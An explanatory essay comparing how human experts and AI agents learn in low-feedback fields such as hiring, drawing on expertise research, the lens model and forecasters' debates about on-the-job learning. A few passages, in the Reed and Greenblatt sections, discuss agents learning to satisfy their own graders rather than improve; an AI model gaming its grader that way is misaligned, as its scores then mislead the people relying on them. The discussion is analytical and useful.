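# Where the human expertise analogy breaks down for AI agents

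## How people learn from feedback, and how AI agents learn

Researchers who study expertise try to determine when experience improves people's judgment and when it only makes them more confident. In hiring, for example, a recruiter who takes on one of 200 applicants may know a year later how that person is doing, but she will never know how the other 199 would have done. More rounds of hiring do not solve this, because each one can show her only how the people she hired perform. Many recruiters do not learn even that. *Expertise*, a chapter of course notes on decision-making, lists recruiters and admissions officers among the professionals who typically do not see how their choices perform.

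Judgement in such work can be very weak. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which 16 agency managers predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with a one-year measure of success, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

Hiring is a low-feedback domain, meaning a field in which people learn the quality of their decisions late, unclearly, selectively or never. AI agents (language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results) can now do work in such fields. Whether they will fail where human experts fail depends on what feedback does for people and how agents acquire their skills.

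### Two conditions for skilled intuition

The standard account comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition was often right. They expected to disagree but found that they agreed on most of the substance, including two conditions that a professional's intuition has to meet before anyone should trust it.

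One condition is that the environment must contain cues that predict the outcome, which Kahneman and Klein call validity. There are very likely early signs that a burning building is about to collapse, so a fire commander has something to learn. Public information about a company hardly predicts how its share price will move, because the price would already reflect anything useful. An environment can have high validity and still be quite uncertain. In poker, for example, a skilled player reliably finds better bets, even though many of them lose.

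The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which means prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that fits this pattern. Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert on accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud, so it seems safer to judge expertise by task than by profession.

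Meeting both conditions does not guarantee skill. *Expertise* describes a 1991 experiment in which 72 MBA students bid for a company 20 times in a row and saw the result of each bid, usually a loss. The best bid was zero, but only five students worked this out.

People's confidence in their judgments is a poor guide to whether those judgments are accurate. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he left each interview convinced that he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive validity. He continued to feel confident in them even after seeing the statistics, and he named this the illusion of validity.

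Klein and Kahneman still disagreed somewhat about when to trust intuition. In an interview published by the consultancy McKinsey, Klein said that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure to make an executive's intuition worth hearing. Kahneman was more wary, especially about nearly unique problems. Both conditions are matters of degree, so a single verdict on a whole field will often be too coarse.

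### Kind and wicked environments

In his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. Feedback is accurate and representative in a kind environment, and missing or misleading in a wicked one. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) retells his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. Meteorologists know a great deal about how weather systems develop and soon see whether their forecasts were right. His example of a wicked environment, quoted in Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, is the emergency room. Staff treat patients and then discharge them or send them to another ward, so they see what happens in the next hour but rarely what happens in the next month.

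In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, the engineer Brooker (2019) quotes a later paper that states the idea more formally. Every inference involves two settings, one where a person acquires information and one where the person applies it. The environment is kind if the two match closely, and wicked if the information from the learning setting is only part of what matters in use, only partly overlaps with it, or is unrelated to it.

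On this definition, wickedness depends on how someone learns, so the same domain can be learned in kind or wicked ways. Commoncog rightly emphasizes this. Diseases have valid cues wherever a doctor sees them, and a hospital that told its emergency staff what happened to their patients would make their learning kinder without changing medicine. The distinction matters more for AI agents than for people, because developers choose almost everything about the setting in which an agent learns.

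Feedback can go wrong in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

Financial professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but Kahneman and Klein write that feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". By the time the result arrives, many other things have happened that could explain it. Success at short-term judgements can also make them more confident in their long-term ones. Careful records help, since the outcome does arrive eventually.

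**Selection.** The recruiter sees outcomes only for people she hired. If she hires only those who interview well, she can't tell whether interviews predict anything, because she has nobody who interviewed badly to compare them with. She would need outcomes for people she would normally turn away, and waiting longer does not provide them.

People's decisions can alter the outcomes they learn from. Hogarth gives an example, borrowed from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. A manager who gives the best projects to the recruit she rated highest creates a milder version of the same problem, because those projects can help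 the recruit succeed. More experience makes the problem worse, since each new case seems to confirm the original judgment.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Psychologists have a way of separating how hard a field is from how well somebody has learned it. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, treats the true outcome and the person's judgement as two separate functions of the same cues. For a recruiter the cues might be test scores, years of experience and an interview rating. Researchers fit one linear formula that predicts the outcome from the cues, and another that predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. In its short form the resulting equation is:

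achievement = G × Re × Rs

- Achievement is the correlation between the judgements and the true outcomes.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge gives the cues the weights they deserve.
- Re is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best linear formula, using these cues, tracks the true outcome.
- Rs is consistency, or how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own formula. A recruiter who rates the same file differently on Monday and on Friday has a low Rs.

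The short form leaves out the term C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²), where C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. C rises above zero when the judge uses a cue that the researchers did not record, or uses the recorded cues in a way that a straight-line formula misses.

Suppose that the cues in an applicant's file predict later performance with Re = 0.4. A recruiter with G = 0.7 and Rs = 0.7 then achieves 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.20. A perfect learner, with both at 1, achieves 0.40. That is twice as good and still not very good. A different kind of learner can improve G and Rs, but to pass 0.40 it has to find better cues, such as a sample of the applicant's work. (A pattern among the old cues that the linear formula missed counts as a new cue for this purpose.)

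The equation lines up roughly with Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Validity sets Re. The opportunity to learn affects G and Rs.

There is good evidence that non-human learners can get closer to the ceiling than people do. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, while 65 found no difference. The formulas were also often wrong, but less often than the professionals. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of this advantage to consistency, which also explains why a formula fitted to a judge's own past ratings can beat that judge. They found no clear cases in which a formula used a highly valid cue that the professional had missed.

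Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results from 259 task environments in 78 papers. Average achievement was 0.55, with G at 0.81, Re at 0.79, Rs at 0.80 and C at 0.05. (Multiplying the averages for G, Re and Rs gives 0.51. The omitted term, which includes C, makes up some of the difference, and an average of products need not equal the product of the averages.) The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and also concludes that people do fairly well on average.

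These averages probably overstate how good judgement is in work with little feedback. Some 208 of the 259 environments in the earlier version were laboratory studies, and most gave participants a chance to learn over repeated trials. Achievement averaged 0.60 where participants had that chance and 0.44 where they did not. The tasks that allowed learning were also more predictable, but learning still helped after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for that. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies with feedback, reasoning that managers and physicians seldom get any. They found average achievement of 0.39, or 0.45 after correcting for measurement error and similar problems. Experts and students did about equally well. Achievement varied widely across tasks. It was 0.96 for next-day temperature forecasts, and about zero for pathologists who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides,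 when the researchers checked their ratings against how long the patients lived.

Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback, meaning information about what happened after each decision, helped people improve. People did improve when given information about the task itself, namely how strongly each cue relates to the outcome. Earlier studies had found outcome feedback useful in simple tasks with two cues, but unhelpful and sometimes harmful in complex, uncertain ones. This makes sense because a single outcome in a noisy field carries very little information, and a person who reacts to each one will often be adjusting to noise. Most of the evidence comes from short laboratory tasks, so it does not show that years of outcomes are worthless to a surgeon. But it suggests that a learner that can get the true relations between cues and outcomes from another source may need fewer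 outcomes of its own.

The lens model describes how accurate a judge is, but not how the judge reaches a judgement. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* proposes a more process-oriented model partly for this reason. The omission is useful when comparing people with machines, because the lens model equation can be applied to any source of judgements, including a language model.

### Where an agent can learn

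A recruiter's experience all goes into one memory and stays there, but an agent learns in four separate places, which differ in where the feedback comes from and how long the lessons last.

**Pretraining** is the first stage of training a language model. The developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of mostly human writing. After each prediction, a training program compares the result with the real fragment and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. This setting is about as kind as possible for learning to predict text, because the feedback is immediate and exact every time, but that feedback is based only on what somebody wrote. A model trained on a thousand confident articles about how to spot a good hire learns to continue such articles, whether or not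 their advice works. If it is also trained on the research on which selection methods predict performance, it has something close to the task information that helped people in the lens model studies.

**Reinforcement learning** usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training changes the model's weights to make the steps that led to high scores more likely. For many programming tasks, the grader can be a program that runs the code and checks the result. No such program exists for hiring, so the developer can either wait a year for the outcome, which gives no information about rejected applicants, or use a substitute. The substitute may be a human rating or model-based feedback, which is a score, critique or preference that another model produces in place of a human judgement or a real outcome.

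**The current context** is everything the model can see during one episode, meaning one run on one task from the first instruction to the end. An agent shortlisting job applicants might read in the company's files that the last five people hired through a certain agency all left within months, and rank the applicants differently as a result. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, and the lesson is normally lost when the episode ends.

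**Stored notes**, or persistent memory, carry information from one episode to later ones. The agent, or the software around it, saves information to a file or database and loads it the next time. The model's weights again stay the same, so the agent is more like a recruiter reading her old notebooks than one changed by ten years of hiring. If nobody records how the new hires turned out, the agent will see its past decisions but not which ones were right.

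The first two of these usually happen before anyone uses the agent for real work. What happens afterwards changes the weights only if the developer collects the results and trains on them. A company could therefore run a hiring agent for years without the underlying model learning anything from work that would give a person a great deal of experience.

### The analogy as an argument

With this in place it is possible to write out the inference from human experts to AI agents in full:

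1. People become reliable in a field only if its cues predict outcomes and the feedback on their own decisions is good enough for them to learn those cues.
2. In low-feedback domains, the feedback on people's own decisions is not good enough for this.
3. Agents depend on feedback on their own decisions in the same way that people do.
4. So agents, like people, will not become reliable in low-feedback domains.

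The premise about people is well supported, though Kahneman and Klein proposed it for intuitive judgement, which they define as recognising a pattern stored in memory. People can also calculate or look things up, and so can agents. The premise about low-feedback domains is nearly true by definition, although some tasks within such a domain may have good feedback. The argument depends mainly on the premise that agents rely on their own feedback as people do, and research on human experts provides no direct evidence about that.

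Part of the conclusion would hold even if that premise were false. Where the available cues barely predict the outcome, Re is low for every learner, and no training method can raise it. The premise matters where the cues are informative but people cannot learn to use them, as in the emergency room. People there fall short on G and Rs, so a learner that could find the right weights another way might do much better. It might also do worse, or make mistakes on different cases, so showing that the analogy fails would not by itself show that agents are reliable.

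Agents differ from people in four ways that challenge the premise. The most obvious is that developers train agents on a written record of human experience far larger than anyone could read in a lifetime, so an agent may start with lessons other people learned, along with their mistakes. Agents can also learn from model-based feedback, which is fast and available for every case, including the applicants nobody hired, but may not match what would really have happened. Third, an agent that starts each task afresh cannot build up experience as a recruiter does, although it also cannot build up the false confidence of the typhoid doctor. Finally, agents run in very large numbers. One recruiter might never notice an error that occurs once in 10,000 applications, while an agent that handles 100,000 will make it about ten times. Somebody still has to find out that those ten decisions were wrong,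 and if the error was to reject a good applicant, there may be no evidence of it.

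## Three views on whether agents share the human limit

People who forecast AI progress have argued about this premise for some time, though rarely in the terms of expertise research. They ask how soon agents could do most office work, or whether an AI company could build a vastly more capable system without first deploying its models in the wider economy. The answers to both questions depend on how an agent becomes good at work that nobody can score quickly.

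Some writers think the lessons an agent needs do not exist until somebody does the work, which would limit any learner, human or AI. Others think agents are at a disadvantage to people because they cannot absorb the feedback that workplaces offer. Still others expect agents to reach the same skill in ways no person could. Most of these writers are discussing white-collar work in general, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to hiring or emergency medicine.

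### Practice needs data that do not exist yet

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues against a popular forecast that AI systems will take over AI research and soon become superhuman at everything else without leaving the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects that a system improving itself in isolation would keep scoring higher on its developers' tests but gain much less ability in the outside world.

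Reed's premise is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. If models were accumulating a single general intelligence, he argues, their abilities should rise together, but they have not. Models could outscore law graduates on the bar exam but were nowhere near able to practise law, and they could still lose at tic-tac-toe. Reed takes this unevenness as a sign that models become good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. He also points to how companies now add skills. Mechanize, which sells training environments (simulated tasks with a grader attached), says each one results from an engineer spending a week on a single failure in a leading model. Reed allows that reinforcement learning may generalise better than this suggests, but he thinks AI companies would have demonstrated it by now if it did.

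Reed next argues that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Plenty of text exists about nearly every job, but most of it is description, commentary or advice, and very little records somebody doing the job step by step. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, on chess commentary instead of games. He tests this by asking a model for strategy advice on a board game such as Dominion. The model writes persuasively because its training rewarded advice that looks good, but Reed does not think the same training would produce an agent that wins. Programming is the main exception, since the text programmers write is the work itself. Nothing similar exists for negotiating, or for deciding which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

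One reply is that future models will be more sample efficient, meaning they will learn more from each example and so need far less data. Reed doubts that the field has a strong record of improving sample efficiency, because he attributes much of the past improvement to better data, not better algorithms. His main answer is that even a learner that gets a thousand times as much from each example still gets nothing from zero examples. He asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and guesses that progress would have required tens of billions of hours of human labour. He claims that developers are now in that position for most kinds of work.

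Developers could also try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed thinks this will fail for two reasons. A model that invents its own exercises has to judge whether it is improving, which it cannot do without real results. Even in software, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems.

His other reason, which he describes as more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of people do when they encounter it. That information doesn't exist until they act, so even a better simulator could not reconstruct it. AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself because the rules of chess determine who has won, but a market has no rules that determine whether a product is good.

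Reed then considers an agent that leaves the data centre knowing little about the outside world but able to learn about it very fast. He replies that its developers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one, so they would face the same obstacle one step earlier. He concludes that superhuman skill in most fields will come only through deployment, which means putting agents to work across the economy and recording the results. An AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy itself, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but that would also be slow and expensive.

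Reed says his claim about missing data is partly a guess. One commenter on the essay accepts much of the reasoning but doubts that the obstacle is serious, because deployment is going ahead anyway and a few easy industries might supply enough data for more general skill to emerge.

Reed's remedy depends on deployment producing a signal, as when a restaurant serves bad food and loses customers. A hiring agent deployed at 1,000 companies would still learn nothing about the applicants it rejected, so the obstacle in low-feedback domains is larger than Reed claims.

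But his contrast between describing a task and doing it seems weaker for judgements than for performances. A negotiator has to respond to dozens of moves that no book can list, whereas a recruiter who ranks files makes a single judgement from cues that researchers have studied for decades. Those researchers' writing can contain the kind of task information that helped people in the lens model studies.

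### Agents cannot keep what a workplace teaches them

In Reed's account, even a perfect learner would still be stuck. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the main problem is the learner itself. He explained this view in a June 2025 essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* while disagreeing with much of it.

Patel asks the reader to imagine teaching a child the saxophone. Normally she blows into it, listens to the sound and adjusts. In his example, each student instead gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no notes would ever be good enough, yet he says users can teach a language model only by writing better instructions. He grants that a model may start out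 better than the average person at many tasks. But he thinks people are useful because they can "build up context, interrogate their own failures, and pick up small improvements" as they work.

Patel's complaint applies even to prompt, clear feedback. An editor can tell a new writer that her openings are too slow, and she will apply the remark to her next fifty articles. Patel found that a model could do something similar within one session. When he wrote essays with one, its first few suggestions were bad, but it began to make good ones after he rejected those and showed it what he wrote instead. It lost what it had learned when the session ended. Even within a long session, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary of their earlier conversation omitted the reason for it.

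This argument is pessimistic about low-feedback domains. Where outcomes come late or never, a supervisor's remarks are often the closest a beginner gets to the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. An agent that cannot retain those remarks lacks both the outcomes and their substitute. But a supervisor who has never seen the outcomes either may pass on mistaken beliefs, and an agent loses nothing by forgetting those.

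Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, extends the point from remarks to the many small judgements that make up a job. A biologist told him and an AI researcher that her recent work involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages (a type of immune cell) or only looked like them. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes her useful, which is that nobody has to build a training pipeline for how macrophages look on her laboratory's slides, and then another for the next small task. He thinks that people do a hundred such tasks a day, that these differ from person to person and day to day, and that developers therefore cannot automate even one job by training in a fixed set of skills.

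He cites as evidence that AI companies pay suppliers to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that most of this spending would be pointless if the companies expected models to learn on the job soon. This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, because a company might pay for spreadsheet training to sell a better product this year, even if it expects models to learn on the job within five years.

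Patel answers two objections. The first is that teaching a skill once in training is cheaper than having every copy learn it at work. He accepts this for common tools, but says people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The second is that companies only need to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century.

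He does not think the handicap is permanent. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI could pick up details and preferences on the job as well as a person can. In December he wrote that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, or until 2030 to 2035, so his estimate had barely changed. He expects gradual progress, with companies soon releasing features that they call continual learning but that only partly deserve the name.

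Patel is then more optimistic about agents than almost anyone would be about human experts. Copies of an agent could do different jobs and bring what they learned back to a shared model, an idea he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. He expects diminishing returns, since the first 1,000 copies working as consultants would learn a great deal and the millionth would learn little that was new.

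Patel and Reed both treat deployment as the main source of new skill, but they differ on what a better learning method would achieve. Patel thinks it would remove the biggest obstacle, because the lessons are already available in the biologist's laboratory. Reed thinks developers could not identify a better method without real problems to test it on.

### Agents can get there by other routes

In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's June essay, including that learning on the job is very useful. Like Patel, he put the middle of his forecast for dramatic change at around 2032. But he denied that agents learn in a fundamentally different way from people. He thought people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, either because a colleague tells them or because they judge the result themselves, and then adjust. In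 his view, developers could use reinforcement learning in the same way, with outside feedback where it exists and the model's own assessment where it does not.

Greenblatt said this works less well for models because they are less sample efficient and worse at robust self-verification. Robust self-verification means correctly judging whether you have done well, even when you are being trained to score well on that judgment. He regarded both as differences of degree, and thought that models and training methods were improving at both.

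He also expected agents to reach very high performance before they learn as efficiently as people do, by using "a bunch of tricks". Developers can build many training environments. Where feedback is scarce, they can use enormous amounts of computation to get more out of each piece of it. They can also "learn once, deploy many". A hospital has to train each new doctor separately, but once one model has learned something, every copy has it. Even if teaching a model a lesson takes 1,000 times the resources of teaching a person, it takes less per learner once more than 1,000 copies use it.

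Greenblatt supported the order of events with a rough calculation. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI companies to soon train models with 10²⁷ operations, more than 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best people while using no more computation than a brain, the extra computation would make it vastly superhuman almost at once. So he thought companies would probably automate AI research first, with models that still learned inefficiently and made up for it with scale.

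Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives more weight to what users could already do in 2025. He asks whether the saxophone comparison holds if the notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words, the student can look up millions more, and the teacher can build tools for her and have her try again from the same state of mind as often as he likes. Patel's writing assistant could begin each session with a collection of his past corrections. The programming agent could record the reason for an improvement in a code comment, which it would see before changing anything.

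Mowshowitz also thinks that Patel underrates how much training people need. Claude Opus estimated that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little under half of that learning on the job, and Mowshowitz found this reasonable. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and, by his count, four years of residency. Few companies had put comparable effort into training a single AI worker. Mowshowitz imagines a company training one for a narrow job and having it pass anything unfamiliar to a supervisor, as a junior employee would. He was inclined to bet against both of Patel's dates, 2032 for learning on the job and 2028 for an AI that could do a small company's taxes from start to finish.

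This reply is strong in cases like the tax example. Mowshowitz argues that a developer can break the task into parts and check each one, and that almost all computer work is like this. He says most of what people do can also be verified within hours. He adds that accountants at a prestigious firm once left city tax off his own return, and that he caught the error by reading the form. But a recruiter, a court judge or an intelligence analyst may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and checking the parts of a hiring decision does not show whether the applicant would have done well. In those fields, even an agent that keeps perfect notes could lack reliable feedback to record.

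Greenblatt's condition about self-verification raises the same difficulty. People can be very bad at judging their own work, as Kahneman's illusion of validity shows. An agent might do better, perhaps because it has read the research on which cues predict which outcomes. Reed would expect it to learn to satisfy its own grader. Greenblatt asks for an assessment that survives this pressure, so he and Reed agree on the danger but disagree about whether developers can overcome it without real outcomes.

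A comment beneath Patel's December essay makes another version of the argument from scale. It compares people with the whole collection of agents, which could notice a missing skill, build the environments to teach it and retrain itself. The collection might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but it would still learn faster if tens of thousands of copies were gathering that data. With 10,000 copies, it would gather the data in a tenth of the time a person takes to gather theirs.

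The comment gives war as an exception, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars to learn how to win one. Many low-feedback domains share part of this problem. Ten thousand agents can screen ten thousand sets of applicants at once, but if it takes a year to see how a new employee turns out, they all have to wait a year. Patel's macrophage example raises a different difficulty, since very few copies can share the work of learning a lesson that applies in only one laboratory.

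### The feedback gap in the AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, depicts AI systems that automate programming and then AI research by the end of 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, one of its supporting documents, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) and forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. They also tried to estimate how much harder work becomes when nobody scores it.

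The more detailed of their two models starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which an agent can check its score at any time. It adds seven gaps between excelling at those tasks and doing the real job. One gap is "working without externally provided feedback". Before crossing it, an agent can complete month-long projects in large codebases when given clear instructions and tests. To cross it, the agent has to do the same without the tests and with only a vague description of what the project should deliver. The forecasters measured each gap in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate, and expected the calendar time to be shorter because AI would be speeding up research.

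| Forecaster | Central estimate (months) | 80% range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| Lifland | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| FutureSearch (two forecasters) | 18.3 | 1.7 to 58 |

Lifland began with best-of-K, in which an agent makes several attempts and the scorer keeps the best one. He guessed that losing this would set agents back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this accounted for only part of the gap to work that is very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied the delay by between two and ten. He then subtracted most of the result because he thought an agent able to handle massive projects must already have learned to cope with a good deal of poor feedback.

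Jurkovic reasoned similarly and estimated a gap of 12 to 24 months, about half of which he expected earlier progress to have closed. That leaves 6 to 12 months, yet his central estimate is 3, partly because of how the model calculates it. The central estimate is always the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, in this case √(0.5 × 18) = 3. Jurkovic lowered the low end because he thought training on easily scored tasks might carry over well to other tasks, and this lowered his central estimate too.

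FutureSearch considered this the largest of the seven gaps. Its forecasters noted that agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so losing the scores would hurt agents more. They also expected the work to involve dozens of people whose wishes are unclear and keep changing. They thought progress was more plausible because the forecast covered only programming for AI research. That narrow scope also means even a correct estimate would not carry over to hiring or medicine.

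Some critics thought the forecast allowed too little for this. Agents had made their measured progress on tidy tasks with clear feedback, and if they had learned narrow habits from them, they might master such tasks and still struggle with open-ended ones. A defender replied that such a system would not count as a superhuman coder and that the forecast had already added time for the gap between the two kinds of task, but granted that the adjustment might be too small. Lifland himself had raised a similar doubt, writing that he and others had repeatedly seen less real-world impact than they expected from progress on easily scored tests. Agents might keep improving at checkable work largely by trying many things and seeing what succeeds, which would help them much less on work where they can't tell what succeeded.

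The forecasters answered the wider complaint, that they had guessed too many of their numbers, in a disclaimer added in December 2025. They said that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and that there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively without it. This is a fair defence of making an estimate, but it gives little reason to trust this one, in which the top of Lifland's range is 56 times the bottom.

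A more basic objection also follows from Reed's argument. Measuring the gap in months of progress assumes that ordinary progress inside AI companies will close it. If closing it requires data that only deployment can create, that progress would not be enough, however long it continued.

Several of these people later moved their dates, mostly for other reasons. In May 2025 Lifland moved this model's median from December 2028 to March 2030, but none of the changes he listed concerned the feedback gap. In December he and his colleagues reported a programming error that had shifted the result by about nine months, more than either he or Jurkovic had allowed for the loss of feedback. They also pointed readers to a new model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, told Patel in 2025 that he now expected the decisive acceleration in 2028, a year later than he had expected when writing the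 scenario. He said that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about learning on the job. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expected automated programming to speed up the research needed to achieve it.

### Four points of dispute

The three views conflict on each of the four differences between agents and people. The disputes are over whether reading about other people's experience can replace one's own, whether feedback from models can substitute for real outcomes, how much an agent loses by starting each task without memory of earlier ones, and what large numbers of copies add. Patel and Greenblatt discuss how copies could share a lesson but say little about whether anyone would notice the rare mistake the lesson should come from. Reed does not discuss memory or the number of copies at length, so his entries on those points are inferences from his argument.

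| Point of dispute | Reed: the limit binds any learner | Patel: agents are worse placed than people | Greenblatt and Mowshowitz: agents get round the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written record of human experience | Helps little unless the text is the work itself, as in programming | Gives agents a good starting level, but not what is specific to one workplace | Gives agents far more to learn from than any person has, and good examples can fill many of the gaps |
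| Feedback made by models | Scores rise while real ability does not | Developers would have to build a grader for every small task, and jobs contain too many of them | Works if models become good at checking themselves, or if people can split the task into checkable parts |
| Starting each task afresh | Better learning methods will not help much without real problems to learn from | The main handicap, and one that may last into the 2030s | Notes, long inputs and regular retraining can make up for much of it |
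| Large numbers of copies | Useful only once the copies are at work in the economy | Of little use until agents can learn on the job, then very powerful, with diminishing returns | One expensive lesson can serve every copy |

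## Does reading other people's experience replace one's own?

An emergency doctor rarely learns what happened to a patient a month after discharge, but a researcher with access to the hospital's records can find out and publish the answer. The doctor may learn from the study which symptoms she has been taking too lightly, even though she won't learn how her own patients did. Professionals have always learned from other people's experience in this way, and pretraining lets a model do so far more than anyone could in a career.

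A surgeon might perform a few thousand operations in a lifetime. Pretraining text includes case reports from surgeons all over the world, studies that followed patients for years, and research on where experts go wrong. A recruiter is unlikely to have read the study of agency managers and insurance salesmen, but a language model's training data may well include it.

Learning from other people's experience challenges the premise that agents depend on feedback on their own decisions. Somebody has to discover how decisions turn out, but it doesn't have to be the agent. Reading could still fail to replace experience if the outcomes are missing from the written record, or if reports of them are outweighed by the much larger amount of text by people who never saw any outcomes.

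### How a copy can beat its source

Psychologists showed long ago that a simple model of a person's judgements can do better than the person. This is relevant to language models, which are much more complex but also learn by imitation in pretraining, and so seem limited to being as good as their sources. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each assessed 861 psychiatric patients. They saw only each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, with one weight for each of the 11 scores, without using the patients' real diagnoses.

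Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they came from. The typical correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. To check that the formulas were not just fitting quirks of the cases used to build them, Goldberg built each one from a seventh of the cases and tested it on the rest. The formula still predicted better than the psychologist it came from for 79% of the psychologists.

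The formulas did better because they were consistent. In the lens model, each formula keeps the psychologist's G (choice of weights) and raises Rs (consistency) to 1, but loses any valid pattern that a linear formula can't express. In Goldberg's data, consistency added about 0.07 and losing those patterns took away about 0.05, leaving a small gain.

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear formulas with random weights do better than human judges. He noted that in formulas fitted to judges or to outcomes, researchers code each cue so that it rises or falls steadily with the outcome. This suggests that much of the value lies in knowing which cues matter and in which direction, and text can convey that fairly easily.

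Goldberg's formulas remove one person's random errors. Combining many people's judgments can remove more errors, as long as the people go wrong on different cases. Suppose that each doctor in a group diagnoses 70% of cases correctly and the group goes with the majority. If the doctors' errors are independent, adding doctors soon makes the group very accurate. Now suppose they all learned the same false rule, which misleads all of them on the same 20 of every 100 cases. On the other 80, each doctor is right 87.5% of the time and errs independently, so each still gets 70% right overall.

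| Doctors voting | Group accuracy with independent errors | Group accuracy with one shared false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

With the false rule, the group can't get above 80% no matter how many doctors vote. Anyone who tested a single doctor would see no difference between the two groups.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that a language model can benefit from this effect without an organised vote. They trained small models to predict the text of chess games from Lichess, an online chess site whose database held about a billion games. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and did not give the models the rules or show them a board. They then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

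The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. (Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues give about 1450 for the first model.) The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement appeared only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely output more strongly. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the people in its data did, blunders included. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, such a model never outperforms its best source, because its average score is the average of theirs. Near 0, the model almost always plays its most likely move. Suppose 60% of weak players find the right move in a position and the rest make various mistakes. A model at a temperature of 1 finds the right move 60% of the time, and a model near 0 finds it nearly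 every time. Lowering the temperature therefore works like a majority vote, so if 60% of players make the same blunder, a model near 0 will make it nearly every time too.

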